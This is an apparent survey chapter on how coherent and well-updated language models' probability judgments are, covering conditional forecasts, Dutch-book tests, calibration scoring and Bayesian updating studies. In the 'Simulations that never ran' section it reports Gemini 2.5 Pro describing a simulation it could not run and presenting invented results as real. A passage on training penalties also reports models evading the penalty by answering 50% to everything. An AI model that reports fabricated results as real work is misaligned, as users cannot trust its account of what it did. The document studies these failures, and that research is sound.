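Two unconditional forecasts can imply a conditional one. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an AI agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8% and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. Austria is one of those countries, so by the ratio formula, the probability that Russia invades Austria, given that it invades at least one of them, is 0.07 / 0.08 = 87.5%. The two forecasts obey the laws of probability, since 7% is less than 8%, but the conditional probability they imply is absurd.

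The company, which sells forecasts by AI agents, has a language model review each agent's forecasts for conflicts of this kind and revise them. In the example, the model would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot. The average size of the revisions, in percentage points per question, measures inconsistency. Among nine agents, the one built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision (0.96 points) and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04). The Opus 5 agent was also the most accurate and the Sonnet 5 agent the least, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

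The revisions improved all nine agents' Brier scores by 0.0003 to 0.0031, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. This result is better than the ArbitrageForecaster's, but the two methods are very different. The reviewing model has to supply the information that Austria is an unlikely target, because it doesn't follow from the probability axioms, so the revisions add that model's information to the agent's forecasts. The inconsistency measure may also partly measure disagreement with a good forecaster, which would help explain why it correlates with accuracy.

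FutureSearch was testing its own method. It treats Opus 5's position as provisional because that model's training data end close to the dates of the questions. It also reports that leading agents now rarely fail simple logical checks outright. If so, the violation rates for o1-mini are out of date, and it is more useful to look for absurd implied conditionals.

### What "if" can mean

The conditional check assumes that "How likely is A if B?" means P(A|B), the credence in A that would be appropriate after learning B and nothing else. The same question can also mean how likely A would be if someone caused B.

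In the earlier bill example, P(B) was 0.4 and P(A|B) was 0.75. Suppose the committee approves popular bills and rejects unpopular ones, and this bill has a 40% chance of being popular. Once approved, a popular bill has a 75% chance of becoming law and an unpopular one has a 10% chance. Someone who learns that the committee has approved the bill can infer that it is popular, so their credence that it will become law should be 0.75. A lobbyist who could force the committee to approve the bill would learn nothing about its popularity by doing so, so their credence that it would then become law should be 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

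A person who asks a model what will happen if they take some action usually needs the lobbyist's number. A model that gave this number would fail the conditional check, because 0.36 × 0.4 is 0.144, but P(A and B) is 0.3. Some apparent incoherence could come from ambiguity about which number is wanted, and the check cannot distinguish it from a real mistake.

On a third reading, the question is how likely the sentence "If B, then A" is to be true. On the simplest account in logic, the sentence is false only when B is true and A is false. The chance that the committee approves the bill and it still fails is 0.1, so the sentence has a probability of 0.9, well above P(A|B). The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no account of when conditional sentences are true makes their probability always equal the conditional probability.

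Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, tested whether language models distinguish three judgments about a conditional sentence: how likely the outcome is on the stated supposition, how probable the whole "if" sentence is, and how acceptable it is. Four open models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen2.5, rated each of these from 0 to 100 for 144 sentences taken from an earlier psychology experiment.

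The last two ratings can differ from the first because an "if" sentence suggests that its two halves are connected. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd even if the TV almost certainly works, since the socks have nothing to do with it. All four models gave higher ratings to sentences with a higher conditional probability. Most also gave higher ratings when the first half of the sentence supported the second. After adjustment for conditional probability, Qwen2.5 72B's ratings were 30 points higher when the first half supported the second than when it was irrelevant. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings showed almost no such difference until the prompt included worked examples, which raised it to 19 points.

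The people in the original experiment gave similar ratings for probability and acceptability. Models that received worked examples or reasoned step by step rated probability 5 to 12 points higher than acceptability. Larger models were not consistently closer to the human pattern. A safer way to elicit a conditional credence is to ask "Suppose B. How likely is A?", because a rating of the whole sentence also depends on whether B seems relevant.

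### Two estimates from a model's activations

Researchers can also try to read a conditional credence from a model's activations. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did this with probes in twelve open models. To measure how well a belief holds up alongside other things the model accepts, they took the other statements the model does not reject and calculated the share for which the belief's probability, conditional on the statement, stays above a threshold.

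The conditional probability of A given B was estimated in two ways. The direct method feeds the model a sentence such as "Given B, A" and uses a probe to estimate how strongly the model's activations support "true" rather than "false" or "neither". The joint method feeds it "B and A", estimates the probability of every combination of truth values, and derives the conditional probability by division.

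The two methods estimate slightly different quantities. In the direct probe's training data, "Given B, A" is labelled true when A is true and B is not false, and neither true nor false when B is false. In the bill example, a perfect direct probe would therefore return 0.3, the probability of A and B together. The joint method would divide this by 0.4 and return 0.75, as the ratio formula requires. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the direct estimate is not a normalised conditional probability, but they prefer it because it puts conditional and individual beliefs on the same scale. The discrepancy should be smaller in their experiment because they condition only on statements that the model does not reject.

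The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, with a positive correlation for every model and subject. Their stability scores differed substantially, and those from the joint method bunched near 1. "A and B" and "B and A" also produced different probabilities, although coherent credences would be equal.

At most 0.21% of the pairs tested with the direct method were exactly coherent under a version of probability theory that allows for "neither". The typical correction needed for coherence was modest, at 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words.

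Dies and colleagues then compared pairs of beliefs that a model held with similar probability but different stability. When a user repeatedly challenged the model, its support for the less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was clearly above zero in only 11 of them. The stability scores seem to carry some information about how a model behaves, but they depend too much on the method to serve as exact conditional credences.

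### Scoring conditional forecasts

None of this shows whether conditional forecasts are calibrated. Only forecasts whose condition comes true can help show that. The others are like refunded bets, so Paleka and colleagues give a conditional question a score of zero when its condition fails.

This rule still rewards honesty, because it multiplies the usual expected Brier penalty by P(B). But the incentive weakens as B becomes less likely. Reporting 0.5 when the actual credence is 0.7 adds 0.02 to the expected penalty if B has a 50% chance, and only 0.0004 if B has a 1% chance. At 1%, only one in a hundred conditional questions, on average, can be scored.

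A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so the scored forecasts may be unrepresentative. Suppose a model makes 200 conditional forecasts, all of 70%. Half have conditions with a 90% chance of coming true, and for these the predicted event would follow 70% of the time, as forecast. The other half have conditions with a 10% chance, and for these the event would follow only 30% of the time. About 90 of the likely conditions come true, followed by 63 of the predicted events. About 10 of the unlikely conditions come true, followed by 3 events. That makes 66 events in 100 scored cases, so the model looks nearly calibrated. If all 200 conditions had come true, the figure would have been 50%. The model's forecasts about unlikely conditions are badly wrong, but only about 10 of them are scored.

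Forecasts about the effects of a decision are also hard to check when the decision depends on information the model didn't use. Suppose a model gives each of 100 proposed projects a 70% chance of success if the government funds it. With funding, half would succeed 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so 70% is right on average if the government funds them all. If officials recognise the stronger projects and fund only those, 90% of the funded projects succeed and the model looks underconfident. Its 70% was too low as a forecast of what happens on learning that a project has received funding, but correct as a forecast of what funding every project would achieve. The second forecast can't be checked against the record, which contains no data on the projects that officials turned down.

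### Different numbers without disagreement

Because a conditional credence depends on its assumption, two systems can report different numbers while agreeing completely. Suppose one system gives a bill a 75% chance of becoming law if the committee approves it, and another gives it a 90% chance if the committee approves it by a wide margin. Both may think that wide and narrow approval are equally likely, and that the bill has a 90% chance after wide approval and a 60% chance after narrow approval. The average of 90% and 60% is 75%, so each system would give the other's answer if asked the other's question.

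AI systems often leave their assumptions unstated. One system may assume that the government will stay in office, or rely on a simplified model known to be false, while another averages over the alternatives. Two systems can also disagree while reporting the same number. If the first reports 75% given approval and the second reports 75% given approval by a wide margin, the second is more pessimistic about the bill, provided that a wide margin helps it. A fair comparison requires asking both systems for the probability of the same event on the same assumption.

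## Betting against a model's share-price forecasts

Paleka and colleagues looked for incoherence in answers to a few related questions at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the most profitable Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts. They queried fifteen language models 365,100 times in total for probabilities about share prices. About 95% of the queries went to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

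### Fourteen events from four ranges

The researchers drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 "stock-days". For each one, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the returns by their standard deviation, so 1 means a rise of one standard deviation and −1 means an equally large fall.

The next day's return must fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, made up of four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. The ranges determine the logical relations between the events.

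The fourteen answers are coherent if the four ranges can be given probabilities that add up to 1 and make each answer the sum of the probabilities of the ranges it covers.

### The largest guaranteed profit

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that both directions matter, because finding a Dutch book proves the model's answers incoherent, and if the search finds none, no other test of the same answers can prove them incoherent.

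Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ the amount a bettor stakes on it at that price, with a negative amount for a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if range j belongs to event i, and 0 otherwise. If the return lands in range j, the bettor's profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The bettor looks for the stakes that

- make the guaranteed profit t as large as possible,
- earn at least t in each of the four ranges, and
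- add up to no more than 1, ignoring minus signs.

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly and exactly.

In one of the paper's more incoherent cases, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. Using tickets that each pay $100 if the return lands in the given range, the bettor buys the first two for $40.00 and $38.33 and sells the third for $81.67, which leaves $3.34. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays the $100 that the bettor owes on the sold one. Otherwise no ticket pays. The stakes total $300, so the guaranteed profit is about $0.011 per dollar staked.

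The same number measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent, and any other fix would also have to change at least one of them by 0.011 or more.

If some coherent forecast is within a distance d of every stated probability, the bettor's guaranteed profit can't exceed d. No set of bets guarantees a profit at the coherent prices, and changing each price by at most d changes the cost of a dollar's worth of bets by at most d. When d is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, the minimax theorem, a result about games between two opponents, implies that the bettor can always guarantee a profit of d, so the largest guaranteed profit equals that distance.

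A forecast can be inaccurate even if betting against it doesn't guarantee a profit. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. A bettor who knows how shares behave would win nearly every time, but one who knows nothing about shares can't guarantee a profit.

### Coherence and accuracy across fifteen models

Betting against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts guaranteed an average profit of $0.002 per dollar staked. The profit was at least $0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least $0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain profits this large, because the model reported four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most $0.00005.

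It was still the most coherent of the fifteen models, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199, which means that a typical set of its answers had to change by about 20 percentage points somewhere to become coherent. The models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, which may have affected the ranking.

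The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. One reason is that a share's return on a single day is very hard to predict, so every forecaster makes large errors. Another is that the guaranteed profit depends on the largest change needed in a set, while the Brier score averages the squares of all fourteen errors.

More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is expected, because one wildly wrong answer can worsen both scores. Several models also have training data that extend past the dates in the sample. A model that recalled the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate, although hiding the companies' names makes recall less likely.

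Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, higher than for the next day's return.

### Joint events and irrelevant remarks

Adding 16 joint events about two stocks, such as both landing in the top range, raised the average profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by 0.0024. A higher profit indicates less coherent forecasts, but extra events can only raise the profit or leave it unchanged, because they give the bettor more choices.

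The researchers therefore compared sets of eight events. In the "linked" sets, the probabilities of four joint events had to add up to the probability of one range for the first stock. The "dispersed" sets had the same number of joint events but no such constraint. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison that used two days instead of two stocks. The number of questions was therefore not the only factor, because the added logical relations also exposed more incoherence.

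The model's coherence also depended on the prompt. Telling the model how many of the past returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company.

Asking about an event and its opposite in the same query reduced the profit, and asking about all fourteen events together reduced it almost to the level of rounding error. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore produce coherent probabilities when all the questions are in one query. Most of its incoherence is stable across repeated queries, so averaging five answers to each question reduced the profit only a little. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

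In the last experiment, the researchers added remarks that should not affect the forecast. "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% both significantly increased incoherence. The remarks with the largest effects were that the user felt optimistic and that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Irrelevant details could increase the profit about tenfold.

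Suppose, for example, that a model gives a rise and a fall 50% each, and the remark's anchor of 70% pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards it. Both answers become 52%, so they total 104%, and a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.02 per dollar by betting against both. These two-point shifts would hardly affect the Brier score.

All the experiments with prompts used GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers chose partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. Other models may respond differently.

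### Errors in a consistent direction

The guaranteed profit measures the size of the incoherence but not its cause. An earlier study looked for patterns in the errors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that are zero for any coherent forecaster, such as

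P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' sums deviated from zero in the same way as people's do. The deviations grew as the added terms increasingly outnumbered the subtracted ones. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation is that the models, like people, move every estimate towards 50%. Suppose the underlying credences are 30% in A, 20% in B without A, and 50% in A or B, which are coherent because the first two add up to the third. If each moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, they become 34%, 26% and 50%, and the first two minus the third is 10 percentage points instead of zero. The shifts cancel out in a sum with equally many added and subtracted terms.

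A similar pattern appears in Jev, a newer kind of system from the company TypeSafe. Jev is a "typed-decision model", which answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested it on 160 items, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. For example, a passage may support a claim, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked Jev whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which of the three was right.

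For comparison, they put the same questions to the open model Qwen3.8-27B, using both its token probabilities and its verbalised confidence. The table covers 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about whether a label applies and the other about whether it doesn't. The second column shows how far the sum of the two probabilities was from 100%, on average. The last two columns count the pairs in which both probabilities were above 50% and the pairs in which both were below 50%.

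| System | Average gap, percentage points | Both above 50% | Both below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 29.3 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbalised | 12.2 | 47 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent, but its gap was about five times what random variation between its answers would produce. Qwen's two sets of numbers were incoherent in opposite directions, so its errors depend partly on how researchers obtain its probabilities.

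When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gave them probabilities that added up to 114% on average. Exactly one label is right for each item, so the average probability should be 33.3%, but Jev's was 38.0%. This is also a calibration error, and it can be detected without knowing which labels are right. A calibration test on the multiple-choice questions would have missed it, because Jev's probabilities for the three options always add up to 100% there.

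Jev also gave too little probability to statements that one of two labels applied, averaging about 62% instead of 66.7%. A pull towards 50% would produce both errors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have lowered Jev's probabilities for "not this label", which were about right on average.

Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev did not become more coherent when it received all the questions about an item in one request. Some of its incoherence may come from sensitivity to wording, since "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event here, but Jev gave them probabilities that differed by 6 points on average. For users who need probabilities for all three labels, asking the multiple-choice question is better than combining three separate yes-or-no answers.

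### Repairing incoherent forecasts

The most direct repair is projection, which replaces a set of forecasts with the coherent set that requires the smallest total squared change. In an election example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more likely. Projection changes both forecasts to 45%.

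*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that projection lowers the total squared error whatever happens. If the candidate loses, for instance, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.405, but the error of the first forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. A user who cares about only one of the forecasts may therefore end up with a worse one.

Yuan and colleagues tested several repairs on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, stricter or looser versions of the event, and, where possible, a set of alternatives. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast every question separately and gave its reasons.

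The researchers then trained a smaller model, from the Qwen3.6 family, to read all the forecasts and reasons in a group and revise the probabilities. Its training gave roughly equal weight to a low Brier score, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and its Brier scores cover only the ForecastBench questions. "Sums" covers probabilities that should add up to 100%, and "order" covers events where one implies another.

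| Repair | Brier score | Incoherence in sums | Incoherence in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no coherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, no reasons shown | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
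| Trained model, ten forecasts of the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Projection did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy improved with the trained model, whose Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, but worsened when GPT-5.1 had to satisfy the rules without access to its earlier reasons.

However, the improvement in accuracy did not come from coherence. Removing the coherence penalty left the Brier score about the same, as did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of one question. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the accuracy gain but little of the coherence gain. The trained model's lead over a simple average of ten forecasts was not statistically significant.

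Training for accuracy made the forecasts more coherent even without a penalty. Andrews cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes also reduced incoherence without targeting it.

### Penalising incoherence during training

The guaranteed profit can serve as a penalty during training. Dragonevskiy tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, in a manuscript that has not been peer reviewed. Dragonevskiy trained the model to judge factual claims true or false, and added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee from its probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim in two question formats.

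In the first experiment, the median profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone. But accuracy on new facts averaged 78.9%, compared with 86.2%, and two of the four runs failed. A model can avoid the penalty by answering 50% to everything, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with one another but are unrelated to the truth. Damani and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a model on the Brier score without a reward for correctness.

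Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for training on the facts alone, and accuracy was slightly higher (84.8% against 83.2%). Two of the ten runs still failed the stability test, one narrowly.

The Brier penalty reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 without any penalty for incoherence, but the profit from asking about the same claim in two formats fell only when the incoherence penalty was added.

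One of four runs with a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with different settings avoided this, but they are too few to show that the problem is solved. Before this training, the larger model showed almost no incoherence on most of the tests that used one question format. It also gave nearly every answer a probability close to 0 or 1, including answers about fictional people and places for which it had no evidence.

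## Revising credences as evidence arrives

Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.2 that a machine part is cracked. A test is positive for 60% of cracked parts and 10% of uncracked ones. Among 100 parts like this one, 20 are cracked, and 12 of those test positive. Eight of the 80 uncracked parts also test positive. So 12 of the 20 parts that test positive are cracked, and the engineer's credence should rise to 0.6 after a positive result.

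Odds make the calculation quicker. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by six gives 6 to 4, which is a credence of 0.6 again. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

If a forecaster moved to 0.3 for "cracked" and 0.7 for "sound", its credences would be wrong but coherent, so no bookmaker could guarantee a profit by betting against it. Detecting the error requires knowing what the new credence should have been. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave language models two tasks for which the correct credence can be calculated.

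### Animals and invented proteins

In one task, the model plays twenty questions, trying to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidates, and after each answer it estimates how likely each candidate is to fit all the answers so far. Dividing these estimates by their total gives the model's posterior.

No official figure exists for the probability that the answer to "Does it live mostly in water?" is "yes" for a capybara, so the researchers used the model's own estimate. Suppose the model puts that probability at 0.9 for a sea otter and 0.45 for a capybara, and is certain that the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is "yes" for both. If the two animals were equally probable at first, then after a "yes" to each question the otter should be twice as probable as the capybara, 0.67 to 0.33. If the model instead rates both animals as 90% likely to fit the two answers,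 its posterior is 0.5 for each, which contradicts its own likelihoods. The game tests only this internal consistency, so a model that was wrong about capybaras could still pass.

The comparison also assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a certain monkey being able to swim, and the questions include "Can it swim?" and later "Can it cross a river by swimming?" Multiplying the two likelihoods gives 0.49, but the probability of two "yes" answers should be closer to 0.7. Some of the inconsistency the researchers measured may come from this assumption.

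The other task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each "world" contains eight fictional kinds of protein with eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the distribution of every attribute for every protein, the prior, and the results so far. The model then has to state the probability of each protein. Because the names and numbers are invented, the model can't have learned the answers in training.

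In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and a formula gives the posterior. In the hard version, attributes affect one another and each experiment's result depends on several of them. No formula gives the posterior in this version, so the researchers estimated it by simulating 30,000 examples of each protein.

Filbry and colleagues compared the posteriors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each hypothesis, they multiplied the correct probability by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the model's probability, then added the results. The divergence is zero when the two posteriors agree and very large when the model nearly rules out a hypothesis that is still likely. They wanted a measure that penalised this mistake heavily, because conditionalisation multiplies the existing credence and so can never raise it from zero.

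### Coherence within one conversation

Probabilities that don't obey the axioms can hardly count as a posterior, so the researchers first checked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5 32B for coherence. They asked about future events, using ten scenarios for each of three rules, which cover negations, paraphrases and stricter versions of an event. Paleka and colleagues had also checked these rules.

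When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. Gemini, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. When the researchers asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in only three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma in only one. GPT-OSS-120B's credences about share prices had likewise become almost perfectly coherent when it received all the questions in one query.

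The high rates partly reflect a strict standard. Any difference, even one percentage point, counted as a violation, and the researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. In one pair of supposedly equivalent questions, the first asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the second asked whether courts would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

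The results within one conversation matter more for the updating tests, because in those tests the model receives the prior and all the evidence together. These results make it reasonable to treat the stronger models' answers as probability distributions, but they are not evidence that the models revise those distributions correctly.

### Updating with and without reasoning

Five open models first had to give their probabilities without writing out any reasoning. All five diverged substantially from the correct posterior after only a few pieces of evidence, in both twenty questions and the simple version of ProteinWorld.

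The paper uses a small example, with four proteins and equal priors, to show a typical error. An experiment measured an attribute at −1.47. This attribute averages −0.78 in the protein Xylocorein and 0.94 in Nebulase. Given how much it varies in each, the reading is about 29 times as likely if the protein is Xylocorein as if it is Nebulase. The reading practically rules out the other two proteins.

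| Protein | Correct posterior | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, Gemma correctly picked Xylocorein as the most likely protein but treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 29 as if the ratio were less than 2. The divergence between the correct credences and Gemma's is 0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357), or about 0.32. Weaker models' answers in ProteinWorld were hardly better than chance.

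These errors also made the models worse at choosing what to ask next. The researchers compared each model with an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. By the end, the models gave the right answer a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal agent's.

Three of the five models can reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, their divergence in the simple version of ProteinWorld was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent. The models wrote out the likelihoods and applied Bayes' theorem correctly. Their remaining errors came from arithmetic slips and from running out of space mid-calculation. They often used thousands of tokens to recheck a posterior that was already correct.

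Results on the twenty questions task also improved, though less completely. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. Part of the gain may come from how the researchers measured credences, since they used token probabilities for models that did not reason and verbalised confidence for those that did. This problem doesn't affect ProteinWorld, where every model wrote out its probabilities.

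### Simulations that never ran

The researchers tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro at length on the hard version of ProteinWorld. It correctly set up the problem and ruled out solving it with a formula, then chose a suitable method, which was to simulate many random proteins and average the results. It had no way to run a simulation, but it described one anyway and reported made-up results.

The researchers then told it not to simulate, so it reasoned about the averages instead and wrongly ruled out two proteins. Finally, they let it write and run Python code. The table shows its answers in a four-protein example after two experiments.

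| Protein | Simulated reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The invented simulation put 85% on a protein whose probability was 26%. Its divergence from the reference is about 1.1, compared with about 4.9 for the answer with two zeros. The exact size of the second figure is somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers replace zeros with one in a million to keep the divergence finite. With code, the divergence almost disappears. Across the full test, Gemini with code came close to the reference and matched the ideal agent's success.

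Somebody who saw only the final numbers could not have told the invented simulation from the real one, because both sets of probabilities are coherent and both come with a description of the right method. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to a rough calculation instead of inventing a simulation.

Filbry and colleagues also rebuilt BED-LLM, an earlier system in which the language model only estimates how likely a "yes" or "no" answer is for a given animal, and a separate program does the rest, including updating the credences. Three recent reasoning models did about as well at twenty questions when they handled the whole procedure themselves, though the comparison measured how often they guessed the animal, not how accurate their posteriors were. The researchers still recommend keeping an explicit record of the current credences, much as Murphy's forecaster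 does with its written belief state.

The samples are small. Each model played 40 games of twenty questions, and the 40 runs of ProteinWorld came from five worlds, with each of the eight proteins being the right answer once in each world. The success with code comes from one model from 2025. The tasks are also unusually tidy, because the ProteinWorld prompt gives every likelihood or the means to compute it, and the evidence is never itself uncertain.

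More recent commercial models do well on a related task in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each prompt contains a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the model must estimate the probability of the outcome in a new case. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no measurable error when they reasoned and the cases had at most one feature. This standard is somewhat lenient, because an estimate counts as error-free if it leads to the right decision at each of nine cost settings, even if the probability isn't exact.

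Errors appeared with three features and grew with five. In these cases the probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the correct answer from the particular features present, the errors shrank, so the models may have drawn reasonable conclusions from a different assumption about how the data arose.

### The size and direction of updates

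In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct posterior. They computed the probabilities that models trained only to predict text assigned to short statements such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen". They then added a piece of evidence, "I prefer reading social observers", and computed the probabilities again.

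For each pair of authors, the test compares an expected update with an observed one. The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the model assigns to the evidence after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" divided by the probability it assigns after the same sentence with Shakespeare. The observed update is the change in the model's log-odds of Austen against Shakespeare when it is given the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the two should be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 comparisons in ten subject areas.

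The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model in each of five families. The slope is how much the observed update grows per unit of expected update, and should be 1.

| Family | Parameters, billions | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
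| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Larger models had higher coefficients, and the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.906. Imran and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study that found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They suspect that the earlier study's measure, based on the size of errors, penalised models for more confident predictions.

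A model that always moved half as far as it should would score 1, so a high coefficient doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. The slopes are all well below 1, so the models changed their probabilities too little. With the best slope in the table, 0.482, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would count as if the ratio were about 2.4, and the engineer's credence would rise from 0.2 to 0.37 instead of 0.6. Even that model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

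Imran and colleagues can't fully explain the low slopes. They found lower slopes for evidence to which the model assigned a low probability as text. Random error in the expected updates would also lower the slopes. The results depend on treating the probability of a sentence as a credence in what it says, and the researchers describe whether this is valid as an open question. None of the models had more than about 15 billion parameters or any training as an assistant.

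Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, apply a similar idea to credences among four fixed hypotheses. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, the model supplies its own priors and likelihoods, and the researchers multiply them and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's posterior is from the result. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' posteriors don't consistently match that result. They have in mind fields such as medicine and law, where the evidence often doesn't point to a single correct answer and nobody can supply an exact posterior. The method has the same weakness as in twenty questions, since a model with absurd likelihoods can pass by multiplying them correctly.

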